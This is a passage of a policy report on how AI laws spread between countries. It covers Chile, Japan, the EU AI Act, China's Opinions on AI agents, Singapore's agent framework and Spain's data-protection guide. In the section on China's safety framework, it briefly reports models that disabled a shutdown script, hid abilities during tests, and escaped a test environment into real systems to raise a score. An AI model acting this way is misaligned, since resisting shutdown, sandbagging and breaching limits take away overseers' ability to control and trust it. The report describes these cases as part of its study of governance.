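José Antonio Kast, a conservative, became Chile's president in March 2026. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the AI bill "incongruous" and criticised its European focus on preventing risks and banning uses. The government would look to the United States or Singapore to encourage investment and innovation, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). In September, while her ministry drafted a new text, Lincolao led a delegation to Washington that visited the White House and gathered information on other countries' experience, according to Corvalán's *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (2026).

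Lincolao wanted a flexible law with no risk categories. She said in Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) that a country that only observes AI is "a passenger". An early draft would also have let technology companies deduct the full cost of an investment from taxable profits at once. The finance ministry and the president's advisers objected to the cost, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

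The government's text reached the Senate on 4 December. It would let companies develop and use AI without prior authorisation and leave penalties to existing laws, and it postpones debate over tax incentives (Olmos and Rivera, 2026, *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*). The Senate may not accept all of it. In November, a Senate committee tired of waiting for the government unanimously approved the original bill in principle. Experts also worry that a more flexible law could leave people's rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*).

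Lincolao's talk of investment and the proposed tax break are evidence that competition drove the change, but not proof. If officials feared losing business, they should have worried most about countries that compete with Chile for the same data centres, such as Brazil or Argentina. Lincolao cited the United States and Singapore, which are admired examples more than direct rivals. The change also followed an election in which a right-wing government replaced a left-wing one. DellaVigna and Kim found that party control has been the best predictor of which policies US states share since 2000, and something similar may happen between countries.

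### Why Japan declined

Japan's AI Promotion Act sets up a headquarters under the prime minister, requires a national plan and asks companies to cooperate. Officials can investigate when AI harms people's rights and can advise the company responsible, but they cannot fine it.

The Cabinet Office, which drafted the law, said in its summary of the bill that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about the technology. It proposed to deal with harm mainly through the criminal code and existing laws for each industry. The government said it wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Japan had already backed an alternative to the EU's approach in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies and led the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

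Japan borrowed much more from the EU in data protection than in AI. Zhang attributed the data protection borrowing mainly to long contact between Japanese and European officials. Those contacts continued while Japan was writing its AI law, but the EU offered no reward like an adequacy decision. This suggests that the adequacy decision mattered more for data protection than Zhang allows. The comparison is imperfect, because a government that wants to catch up in AI has reasons to avoid strict AI rules, and those reasons did not apply to data protection.

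### Why copying has been limited

One explanation is that the Act is too complicated. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, argues that it combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, which produces a "patchwork effect". If European lawyers struggle to interpret it, officials in a small ministry elsewhere will struggle more. Almada adds that many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, even if they want to.

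Cost is a related objection. The Commission estimated that the 2021 draft would add 6 to 10 percent to investment in a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned put the figure at up to 17 percent. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the Commission's estimate assumed companies were meeting none of the requirements already, and that part of the cost is one-off. Most sellers can also check their own systems. So the common claim that start-ups must pay outside auditors before they can launch anything exaggerates the burden, though they do face paperwork.

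Marco Almada and Anca Radu question whether other countries *should* copy the Act. The EU has a broad power to harmonise rules for its single market but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it built the Act on product-safety law, which measures a risk by how likely and how severe the harm would be. This works for a machine that might crush a hand but less well for discrimination that builds up through thousands of small decisions. According to Crum's summary of their argument in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), the Act could become a global standard and still spread an approach that fails to protect the rights it was meant to protect.

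Other countries do not share the EU's constraint, so a national parliament can write a right to an explanation directly into law. Almada argues that the Act may therefore be less strict than the rules some countries would adopt on their own, in which case complying with it would not be enough to sell there. Brazil's legislators, for example, took the EU's framework and tried to strengthen its protection of rights.

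Copying the Act without the EU's related laws leaves another gap. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* checked how well the Act covers nine ways people could deliberately use AI to cause harm. It found that the Act extensively covered only state surveillance. The Act partly covered four others, including fraud and cyberattacks, and had no provisions aimed directly at the remaining four, including biological weapons. Separate EU laws on platforms, cybersecurity and crime partly fill these gaps, but the institute doubts that other countries will import all these laws together.

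The simplest explanation, and the one that fits the cases best, is that many governments expect more gain than harm from AI. CEPA notes that almost all of them agree on the need to protect privacy, but not on the need to restrain AI. Complexity cannot explain Chile's reversal, because the lower house had already passed a complete text. Lincolao objected to the law's aims, and Japan's Cabinet Office reasoned similarly.

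Political resistance also plays a part. Almada mentions governments that want local solutions for "digital sovereignty", and the Elcano Royal Institute reports that some South African civil society groups object to following European digital rules uncritically. The Trump administration's opposition to EU digital law may have discouraged others, although none of the seven governments has said it dropped a rule because of American threats.

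Greenleaf may still be right that copying is under way, because the Act is young. Greenleaf's count of 172 countries with data protection laws came 52 years after Sweden passed its own, while the AI Act entered into force only in August 2024. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed their AI laws within 16 months of that date. CEPA suggests that a disaster, such as a death caused by a self-driving car, could lead politicians to look for a ready-made law like the EU's.

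The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against that prediction, because Chile's government still announced in August that it would abandon the European model. But nobody died in the intrusions and they did not directly affect Chileans, so a worse accident could still have the effect CEPA describes.

Crum suggests another way to see the Act, as one experiment among several. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call this idea experimentalist governance. Governments face a common problem without knowing what works, so they try different rules, watch one another's results and borrow selectively. Over time their rules may converge on what works, or stay different where circumstances differ.

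Crum thinks other countries are unlikely to copy the whole EU AI Act, and that its outright bans are the part most likely to spread. Crum argues that much of the Act is procedure. Of its 113 articles, 44 cover high-risk systems, and these mostly require companies to assess and document risks. The actual standards are left to later work, so other countries cannot copy them yet. The Act also combines two competing strategies, since national authorities supervise most high-risk systems while the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

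The seven texts partly support this. Four include bans, if Chile's original bill counts, and none reproduces the EU's double system of supervision. But governments have borrowed selectively without seeing results. The most important step in the experiment, measuring the effects so that others can learn from them, is still missing. South Korea may provide the first useful evidence, since its duties for high-impact systems already apply.

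### What this means for agents

Countries that copy the AI Act regulate an agent according to its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk in the EU and would count as high-impact in South Korea, where applicants must know that AI is involved and people must supervise it. Japan's AI law would impose no such duties on the seller. Chile's original bill would have classed the agent as high-risk, but under the government's replacement the seller would be subject mainly to existing laws, such as those on employment. These differences should not cause much fragmentation, because a seller that meets the EU's duties will already have done most of what South Korea requires.

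In most of these countries, the seller of the travel agent from the first section would have to disclose that the agent is AI, but none of the seven texts specifically requires it to ask before spending a customer's money. Adopting the EU's risk categories would not change that, because booking travel is not on the high-risk list.

Deliberately harmful agents are covered even less. The Elcano Royal Institute uses the example of ChaosGPT, an agent someone set up in 2023 with the goal of destroying humanity. It found that the Act addresses such agents only incidentally, through the duties on makers of the most capable models and human oversight of high-risk systems. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Chile's original bill copied the risk categories but not the duties on models, so they lack part of this indirect protection.

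A government that wants to limit what an agent may buy, delete or publish without permission therefore has to write its own rule or find a model outside the EU. Countries that have already copied the Act can still do either, because they can add a separate rule on agents alongside their existing risk categories.

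## China's policy on AI agents

China has a policy specifically on AI agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Three agencies issued it jointly on 8 May 2026: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

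The agencies want to promote agents as much as restrain them. The Opinions implement "AI+", a programme from the State Council, China's cabinet. The programme aims for more than 70 percent adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, rising to 90 percent by 2030 under the State Council's 2025 policy. Half of the 38 numbered items in the Opinions describe uses to encourage, from factory scheduling to drafting court documents.

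### What the Opinions ask for

China's policy defines agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy. The EU instead relies on a general definition of AI systems that is broad enough to include agents. Read literally, the Chinese definition might exclude a system that retains nothing after each task, but no legal duty currently depends on it.

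Item 6 sorts decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. If the travel agent from the first section served a customer in Shanghai, it might be allowed to compare hotels alone but need the customer's authorisation to charge their card. This is a guess, because the agencies asked for clear boundaries but did not assign any action to a group.

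Users also keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over it, even when it acts on its own. The final say is hard to preserve when an agent makes a hotel booking that can't be cancelled, so the seller would have to ask the user first or offer only refundable rooms. The Opinions leave open whether a customer can authorise a whole trip in advance or has to approve each payment.

Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026) suggests how software could record such an authorisation. It would list the user, the agent, the task, a budget of 5,000 yuan, an expiry date, and how many times the agent may pass the task on to other agents. Separate software would check every action against this record before letting it through. If the travel agent hired a payment agent, a simple rule would apply:

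Authority(child) ⊆ Authority(parent)

The payment agent's powers must be a subset of the travel agent's, so it could not spend 6,000 yuan or add a rental car. The Opinions contain only the general principle that agents must not exceed what the user authorised.

Item 7 covers traceability. The agencies want agents to have built-in rules and limits on behaviour, and they plan to explore blockchain and similar tools for verifying and tracing what agents do in important uses. The tracing plan is a research aim for those uses, not a general duty to keep logs. The item leaves out who may read the records.

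Under item 11, oversight depends on the field in which people use an agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulator decide which uses to allow. They can require companies to file information about an agent, test it and recall it, but only "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so the power to require these steps must come from other rules. In lower-risk fields such as office work and entertainment, companies assess themselves and report information, while platforms and industry bodies set further rules.

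The agencies did not list the sensitive sectors. These may include healthcare, transport, media and public security, where item 3 supports compulsory standards.

An industry guide from June 2026 shows what self-regulation may look like. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that its website and a government research institute led work on the guide's five safety levels for assistant agents. The lowest level covers basic compliance, and the highest requires an agent to withstand advanced, persistent attacks. In financial services, the guide requires a person to review any operation that moves money. It also recommends building a trusted source of knowledge into assistants and offers Xinhua's own content as an example.

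### Registering agents

In item 4 the agencies propose to explore platforms where developers register agents. Each agent would have a digital identity and a statement of what it can do, and people could look up its developer and its compliance certificates.

Several organisations have already started setting up identity systems for AI agents. Wang and Xia (2026) reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* that in July officials released seven national standards on how agents identify and work with one another, and issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries. The standards are guidance, so companies need not follow them. In the autumn, the body that runs China's internet domain names launched a platform with Alibaba Cloud, and Securities Times reported that the research institute behind the June guide had opened its own identity network.

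According to IT168, the domain-name body's platform reuses the domain name system and digital certificates. The domain name system, which turns web addresses into network locations, anchors each agent's identity, and the certificates confirm it. The platform records the registration in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Before two agents cooperate, they look up and verify each other, then open an encrypted connection.

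This lets a hotel identify the agent it is dealing with, but not check whether the customer allowed the agent to spend 5,000 yuan. According to Huxiu, the least developed part of China's approach is the system for assigning responsibility when something goes wrong.

### Legal force

The Opinions are a policy document, third in the first section's ranking of instruments. They direct officials but set no penalties and no effective date. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records only their adoption on 8 May. The closest thing to a sanction is item 14, which encourages industry bodies to run voluntary credit ratings and take lawful disciplinary action over conduct such as false advertising.

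Separate measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and some secondary accounts wrongly give that as the date the Opinions became enforceable. Others exaggerate what the Opinions require. AlgeriaTech, a trade site, said the Opinions require filing, testing and recall in healthcare, finance, transport and public safety, but companies would owe these duties only under other rules.

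The Opinions may still have a lot of influence inside China. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, whose analysis appears in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the Opinions are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which need rules for trying out and buying agents. Those organisations usually follow central policy without the threat of a fine. Wang also expects narrow laws on particular risks later.

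Three other documents from 2026 surround the Opinions, and only one of them binds companies directly.

| Document | Date | Force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions | 8 May | Policy document | AI agents |
| Interim Measures on human-like AI services | Published 10 April, in force 15 July | Binding regulation | AI that keeps up an emotional relationship with users |
| Supreme People's Court guidance | 7 September | Policy document for judges | Liability in disputes over AI |
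| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September | Voluntary guidance | AI risks, including those of agents |

**Human-like AI.** The CAC and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures are binding, although they are called interim. They apply to services that imitate a human personality in continuous emotional interaction with users, and they forbid content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or provoke extreme emotions, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The final text excludes customer-service bots and productivity tools, according to the compliance blog Tech Jack Solutions. The travel agent is therefore outside the measures, but a companion app that also books holidays would probably be covered.

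**Court guidance.** The Supreme People's Court has issued guidance on deepfakes, privacy, algorithmic price discrimination and accidents involving autonomous vehicles (Lv, 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*). The court chose a policy document instead of a judicial interpretation, which would last longer but take longer to draft, according to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026). The guidance omits questions on which the court's judges had not agreed, such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted work.

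Older ideas of liability fit agents poorly. For example, providers of generative AI can avoid paying compensation if they promptly delete infringing content after someone notifies them. The court reasoned that a provider cannot foresee what users will type or review every result. But deleting a record of an unauthorised hotel booking would not return the customer's money. The rules on autonomous vehicles are a closer match because they divide liability when a defect and the driver's fault together cause an accident. A judge could apply them by analogy to a user who gave an agent careless instructions.

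**Safety framework.** A national standards committee on cybersecurity wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) identifies four kinds of risk specific to agents:

- Someone steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner gives it too much authority.
- The agent misunderstands its goal, or an attacker replaces the goal.
- An attacker tampers with a tool that the agent uses, or with the data that the tool returns.
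- The agent's memory becomes distorted, or an attacker corrupts or steals it.

The committee also describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. It names no companies, but the last example matches the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer. Geopolitechs reported in May that many Chinese experts considered such scenarios overstated, because people could limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions or shut it down.

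The framework has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Following it is optional, but the law professor Wen Yuheng told Chinese state television that regulators may use the framework as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

General laws also apply to agents. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, people can refuse a decision that significantly affects them if a machine made it alone. A job applicant rejected by a hiring agent in Shanghai could therefore have a claim similar to the one in Lyon.

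### Ways the policy could travel

Item 3 calls on Chinese organisations to help write international standards and to promote domestic ones such as AIP, a protocol for communication between agents. Wang and Xia report that the July standards are already available in English, that Russian and Arabic versions will follow, and that the standards' promoters plan to work with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

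International standardization is the most promising of the routes in the text. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are expected to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If a Chinese design became an international standard, other countries might write it into law without deciding to follow China. They would adopt only what the standards cover, such as identity codes and how agents find each other and call tools, and not China's rules about what an agent may decide.

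**Mutual recognition.** Under item 12, the agencies want testing bodies to accept one another's certificates and results. The item concerns services for agents in general and does not mention other countries, so for now foreign governments gain nothing from it. If recognition extended to foreign laboratories, a company in Hanoi could test its agent at home and sell it in China. Vietnam would then have a reason to adopt Chinese testing rules, much as the EU's adequacy decisions gave countries a reason to adopt the GDPR's rules.

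**Overseas compliance.** In Item 38, the agencies promise to guide Chinese companies on following the rules abroad and to support them in adapting agents to local laws and cultures. This would help Chinese products spread, but not Chinese rules. For example, a Chinese company that sold a hiring agent in France would follow the EU's AI Act with its own government's encouragement. This is the opposite of a Brussels effect, in which companies carry their home market's rules abroad.

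The Chinese company Transsion sells about half of the smartphones in Africa. If a Chinese phone maker's built-in agent asked users in Shanghai to approve every payment, the company might not bother to remove that step in Nairobi. But it could easily do so, because the control is in the software around the model.

Chinese companies let anyone download many of their AI models. A developer in Nairobi who builds an agent on one gets whatever behavior the model learned in training, which may include a reluctance to discuss Chinese politics. The approval steps, logs and registration are separate from the model, and the developer decides whether to add any of them.

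**Training officials.** China announced in 2024 that it would hold ten AI courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at a Chinese government research institute described building AI capacity in the Global South as one of the strengths of China's approach. The framework has a full English translation, which makes it easy to teach from. Zhang attributed much of Japan's borrowing to long contact between Japanese and European officials. Courses could work in a similar way, although a two-week seminar creates a much weaker tie than decades on the same committees.

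### What happened with Chinese-style data controls

China's controls on data exports are a precedent for several of these routes. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and "important" data in China and pass a security assessment before exporting it. The Data Security Law of 2021 added a stricter category, "core" data, for information that matters most to the state. Since 2022 the CAC has assessed large exports of personal data, and companies that export less can file a standard contract or obtain a certificate. In March 2024 the CAC exempted many smaller transfers, partly to reassure foreign investors.

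Vietnam offers the best evidence of countries copying Chinese law. It passed a Cybersecurity Law in June 2018, a year after China's took effect. The law requires companies to store certain user data in Vietnam and hand data to the Ministry of Public Security on request. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reported that the law closely mimicked China's and that Vietnamese officials had attended Chinese training in April 2017. In 2024 Vietnam passed a Data Law with special rules for "important" and "core" data, unusual terms that China's 2021 Data Security Law uses in the same way.

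Even so, Vietnam had required some internet companies to keep a server in the country since 2013, before China's law. China probably influenced the form of Vietnam's controls more than the decision to have them. Vietnam also weakened the rule when it applied it through a 2022 decree. Most foreign companies have to store data locally only if someone has used their service to break the cybersecurity law and they have failed to cooperate with the authorities.

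Vietnam's government borrowed Chinese terms for data but used the EU's risk categories in its AI law, even though China had regulated generative AI since 2023. Friendly relations with Beijing were evidently not enough to make Vietnam follow China on AI. Unlike the EU, China had no general AI law to copy.

The African evidence is weaker. Rwanda's 2021 data protection law requires companies to store personal data in the country unless the regulator authorises otherwise, and Zambia passed a similar requirement that year. The rest of each law looks largely European. Nigeria told companies to keep subscriber data in the country in 2013, almost three years before China passed its Cybersecurity Law, and Russia adopted a well-known localisation law in 2014. African governments had several possible models, and they had their own reasons to keep data in the country, including security and the hope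 of attracting data centres.

Chinese influence is easier to see in infrastructure and internet controls. In 2021 Senegal's president ordered the government to move its data to a national data centre that China had financed and Huawei had equipped. In 2017 a Tanzanian deputy minister publicly praised China for replacing foreign social media with its own sites. Freedom House found that by 2018 representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it studied had attended Chinese training or seminars on managing media and information. It noted that restrictive laws in Uganda and Tanzania had followed increased Chinese activity, but this doesn't prove that the activity caused them.

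Chinese rules seem to spread best when a government already wants more control over information, has close contact with Chinese officials and can borrow from a binding Chinese law. Some countries could meet the first two conditions, but the Opinions are not binding law.

### Whether other governments will copy the Opinions

No foreign government appears to have cited or copied the Opinions by early December 2026, seven months after their release. Ministries can borrow ideas without naming the source, and a draft in Lao or Amharic would attract little attention abroad, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. Still, Russia, Singapore and the Philippines publicly cited Germany's NetzDG within eight months of its passage.

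The form of the Opinions is the main obstacle to other countries copying them. A legislature can copy the EU's list of banned practices almost word for word, but it can't enact an instruction to "explore" a registration platform. Many items also depend on institutions that few countries have, such as an internet regulator that already receives filings from AI companies and can coordinate every other ministry. Officials in a small country who wanted to require approval for payments would have to draft the rule themselves.

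Much of the content is also specific to China. The agencies want agents to reflect mainstream social values, and they list "public opinion guidance" among the uses to develop. They also promote compatibility with domestic operating systems and aim to build a Chinese agent industry. A government without such an industry has little use for half of the text, and a democratic government would have trouble defending the parts on public opinion. Other governments can't learn from the results yet, because the first agents have only just registered.

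Some features may spread anyway, such as the division between user decisions, authorised decisions and the agent's own, because it is simple and does not depend on Chinese institutions. AlgeriaTech has already advised companies to treat this division as an emerging engineering standard. But if another government adopted the same three groups, it would be hard to show that the idea came from China, because software for agents often sorts actions into those it allows, those that need the user's approval and those it refuses, and Singapore had published its framework on agents four months earlier. In a note on the Opinions, the University of Hong Kong contrasted Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one.

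Registration is the part of other countries' agent rules most likely to show Chinese influence. Chinese companies and institutes can supply both the technology and the standards, and a registry lets a government find out who is behind any agent. That would help a bank in Nairobi trace a fraudulent payment. It would also appeal to the security ministries that wanted local data storage, because they could use the registry to identify a journalist's agents.

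## Singapore's voluntary framework and guidance from regulators

Singapore's framework for AI agents is easier to borrow from than China's policy because it consists of practical advice to companies. The media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), wrote it, and the digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

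### What IMDA asks of a company

The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from 20 May and has four parts. The Singaporean seller of the travel agent from the first section would work through them roughly as follows:

1. Assess and limit the risks. The seller considers how much damage a mistake could do and how likely one is. Its agent handles card details, pays for rooms that it may not be able to cancel, and reads web pages that anyone could have tampered with. The seller therefore gives the agent only the tools it needs, and an identity tied to a person or department.
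2. Make people accountable. The seller divides duties among its managers, engineers and security staff, settles its suppliers' duties by contract, and decides which actions need a person's approval.
3. Add technical controls. The seller tests every step of a booking as well as the result, releases the agent gradually and monitors it afterwards.
4. Help users to act responsibly. Customers learn that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong.

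One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its agent's tasks. Dayos scored each kind of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent now handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

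IMDA used feedback from more than 60 companies on the January version in its May revision. The revision adds a way to check whether human approval works. If reviewers almost never reject an action, or decide very quickly, they may have stopped reading the requests. IMDA also expanded its advice on choosing controls. Like Nannini and colleagues, it prefers software that blocks a forbidden action to an instruction telling the agent to avoid it.

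Companies that ignore the framework face no penalty. They remain legally accountable for their agents, however, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. If the travel agent leaked passport details, Singapore's data protection law would apply to the seller with or without the framework. A minister told parliament in October that existing regulations cover agents (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

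The ministry presents the voluntary approach as a balance between guardrails and room for innovation. A binding law would also need to define an AI agent, and IMDA notes that there is no consensus on a definition. The law firm Baker McKenzie still told clients to start aligning their internal controls with the framework immediately. Customers and courts could also use its official description of good practice to judge a company, although no court has to.

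### From Singapore to ASEAN

Singapore's earlier guidance on AI spread through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The bloc's digital ministers launched a guide to AI governance and ethics on 2 February 2024. IMDA led the work and consulted the other governments and industry, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. The guide has the same four headings as Singapore's 2020 framework. Hong Kong's data protection regulator used similar headings in its June 2024 AI framework.

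| Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 | Hong Kong, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance structures and measures | Same | AI strategy and governance |
| Level of human involvement in decisions | Same | Risk assessment and human oversight |
| Operations management | Same | Customising models and managing systems |
| Stakeholder interaction and communication | Same | Communication and engagement with stakeholders |

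ASEAN also kept Singapore's method for the second heading. A company estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from a wrong decision, then chooses whether a person approves each decision, supervises the system or is not involved. The Hong Kong match is weaker evidence of borrowing, because most guides to managing AI would cover these four subjects in some form.

Singapore published a framework for generative AI in May 2024, and ASEAN published a guide on the same subject, with the same nine headings, in January 2025. This transfer took eight months, while the first had taken four years. In between, ASEAN had set up a working group on AI governance chaired by IMDA, so Singapore leads the group that adapts its own frameworks for the region.

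ASEAN does not yet appear to have begun a guide on agents. Its ministers adopted the *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) six days before Singapore launched its framework. They promised to harmonise AI policy under the working group but did not mention agents. The ministers released both earlier guides around their annual meeting, so the next meeting, probably in early 2027, would be the natural occasion for a third.

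An ASEAN guide is not binding, and members can follow other models when they legislate. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, hosted the January meeting, yet its AI law uses the EU's risk categories. Singapore has influenced the region's guidance for companies much more than the region's laws.

### A list that reached Spain in 27 days

Guidance also spreads among data protection regulators, who apply similar laws and meet regularly. Spain's authority, the AEPD, published its 71-page guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* on 18 February 2026, 27 days after Singapore launched its framework. The guide covers organisations that use agents to handle personal data.

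The AEPD's list of actions that need human approval closely follows Singapore's, with the same four categories in the same order and nearly the same examples. One shared example is so unusual that it is unlikely to be a coincidence. In the January version, IMDA illustrated unusual behaviour with an agent that "selects a delivery route that is twice as long as the median distance", and the AEPD's example is an agent that chooses "a delivery path that doubles the median distance". The AEPD also lists Singapore's framework among its references.

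This is the kind of evidence the first section described for process tracing, and it makes the source of the list unusually clear. The AEPD's motive is less clear. It was not learning from results, because nobody could have known within four weeks whether Singapore's list prevented harm. It may have found the list sensible and used it to avoid drafting its own.

The AEPD also borrowed its "Rule of 2" from companies. It began as a security rule for Google's Chromium browser project, and Meta is one of those that adapted it for agents. Under the rule, an agent should not do all three of these things without human supervision: read content that nobody has checked, have access to sensitive information, and act on its own. The travel agent would do all three if it read hotel websites, held passport details and paid automatically. The seller could satisfy the rule by asking the customer to approve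 each payment.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office had published a shorter analysis of agents in January. *Spain Issues Comprehensive Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes it as similar to the Spanish guide, but the AEPD does not list it among its references. The two regulators apply nearly the same law and may have reached similar conclusions separately. South Korea's regulator issued a guide on personal data in generative AI in August 2025. That guide and Hong Kong's framework cover agents as one use of AI among many.

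### The Global Privacy Assembly

More than 140 data protection authorities from over 90 countries belong to the Global Privacy Assembly, which meets once a year. In September 2025 the assembly adopted its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), which Canada's privacy commissioner had proposed. Only the US Federal Trade Commission abstained, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025).

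The resolution explains how to tell whether human oversight is real. The overseer needs the power to change the decision, a clear role, relevant knowledge, enough resources, and a chance to act in time. Organisations should judge overseers by whether they did the checking, not by which decision they reached. Oversight would fall short if, for example, a recruiter had only ten seconds per applicant to confirm a hiring agent's rejections.

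The AEPD's guide has similar criteria, including authority, training and time. But the AEPD had already written about evaluating human intervention in 2024, a year before the resolution, so it may have influenced the resolution, or the other way round.

Regulators can act faster between annual meetings. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X began using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people on a large scale. On 23 February, 61 authorities, by the count of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), issued the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026). The signatories included authorities from Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Britain, but none from the United States or Japan.

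Regulators from dozens of countries were able to agree on a joint text within about two months of a scandal because the statement created no new duties. They reminded companies of existing laws and set out principles such as effective safeguards and quick removal of harmful images. A similar statement on agents would be easy to write after a serious accident.

Singapore's signatory was its Personal Data Protection Commission, which is part of IMDA, the organisation that wrote the agent framework. IMDA therefore has a place in the regulators' network, but the AEPD did not need the network to find the framework, which anyone can download.

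### How the guides compare

| | Singapore's framework | Spain's guide | Global Privacy Assembly resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The organisation that deploys the agent, and the people who oversee it | The organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data | Developers and deployers, for human oversight |
| When a person should approve | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and where the user has set a limit | The same four cases, plus the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions | No list of cases |
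| What to log | Actions, decisions and interactions, with priority for risky ones such as payments | Data used at each step, sources and services accessed, inputs and outputs | Documentation of the oversight |
| Legal force | None of its own | Explains the GDPR, which the AEPD can enforce with fines | None |

Both guides say that a company cannot blame its agent. The AEPD adds that the company should not shift all responsibility to the user or to the employee who supervises the agent. Neither guide fully settles how a company should share the cost of a mistake with its suppliers. IMDA's May version distinguishes the makers of models, platforms, tools and finished systems, but leaves the division of that cost to their contracts.

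**Approval.** IMDA and the AEPD both list payments as irreversible actions that may need approval. The travel agent's seller could follow both guides by adding one approval step before charging a card, and the same step would probably suit China's division between authorised and independent decisions. Most of this is advice, but Spain has a binding duty under Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits automated decisions and usually does not cover an action such as sending an email.

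The laws behind the guides differ more than the guides do. Britain loosened its version of the GDPR's Article 22 in 2025, so companies may automate most decisions if people can ask for a human to intervene. South Koreans have been able to refuse some fully automated decisions since 2024.

IMDA wants companies to make sure nobody can delete the logs of an agent's failures. The AEPD points out that logs contain personal data about customers and staff, who may have a right to see it, and treats excessive retention as a threat. A seller can probably satisfy both by replacing names with codes and deleting routine records early. IMDA mainly wants logs for stopping, debugging and auditing agents, while the AEPD also wants them to help people exercise their rights and to show regulators that the company was careful.

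Singapore's approval list gained some legal force when it reached Spain, though rules can also lose force as they spread. IMDA cannot fine a company for ignoring the list, and the AEPD cannot fine one merely for ignoring its guide. But the AEPD can fine a company for failing to protect personal data, and it could reasonably cite a missing approval step as evidence of that failure.

### When voluntary rules become binding

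Voluntary rules are easy to adopt and quick to change. IMDA revised its framework after four months, while the EU took eight months, fast for a statute, to postpone parts of the AI Act. A company also has little reason to leave a country over advice it can ignore.

A weakness of the voluntary framework is that careless companies can ignore it. IMDA reports how many companies commented on the framework, but not how many follow it. Its case studies come from companies that wanted to show their work, so they are poor evidence of what other companies do.

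Some voluntary guidance has later become law. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act made several of their principles, including human oversight and robustness, duties for high-risk systems, but left environmental goals to voluntary codes. Singapore issued a privacy code in 2002 and passed a binding privacy law ten years later.

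Other guidance has stayed voluntary. Canada published a code for generative AI in 2023 to cover the period until its AI bill passed. The bill lapsed in January 2025, and companies that never signed the code still have no duty to follow it. Singapore has not turned its 2020 framework into a statute either. These outcomes depended on whether legislation passed rather than on how well the guidance was drafted, since the EU and Canada both planned to legislate but only the EU passed its bill.

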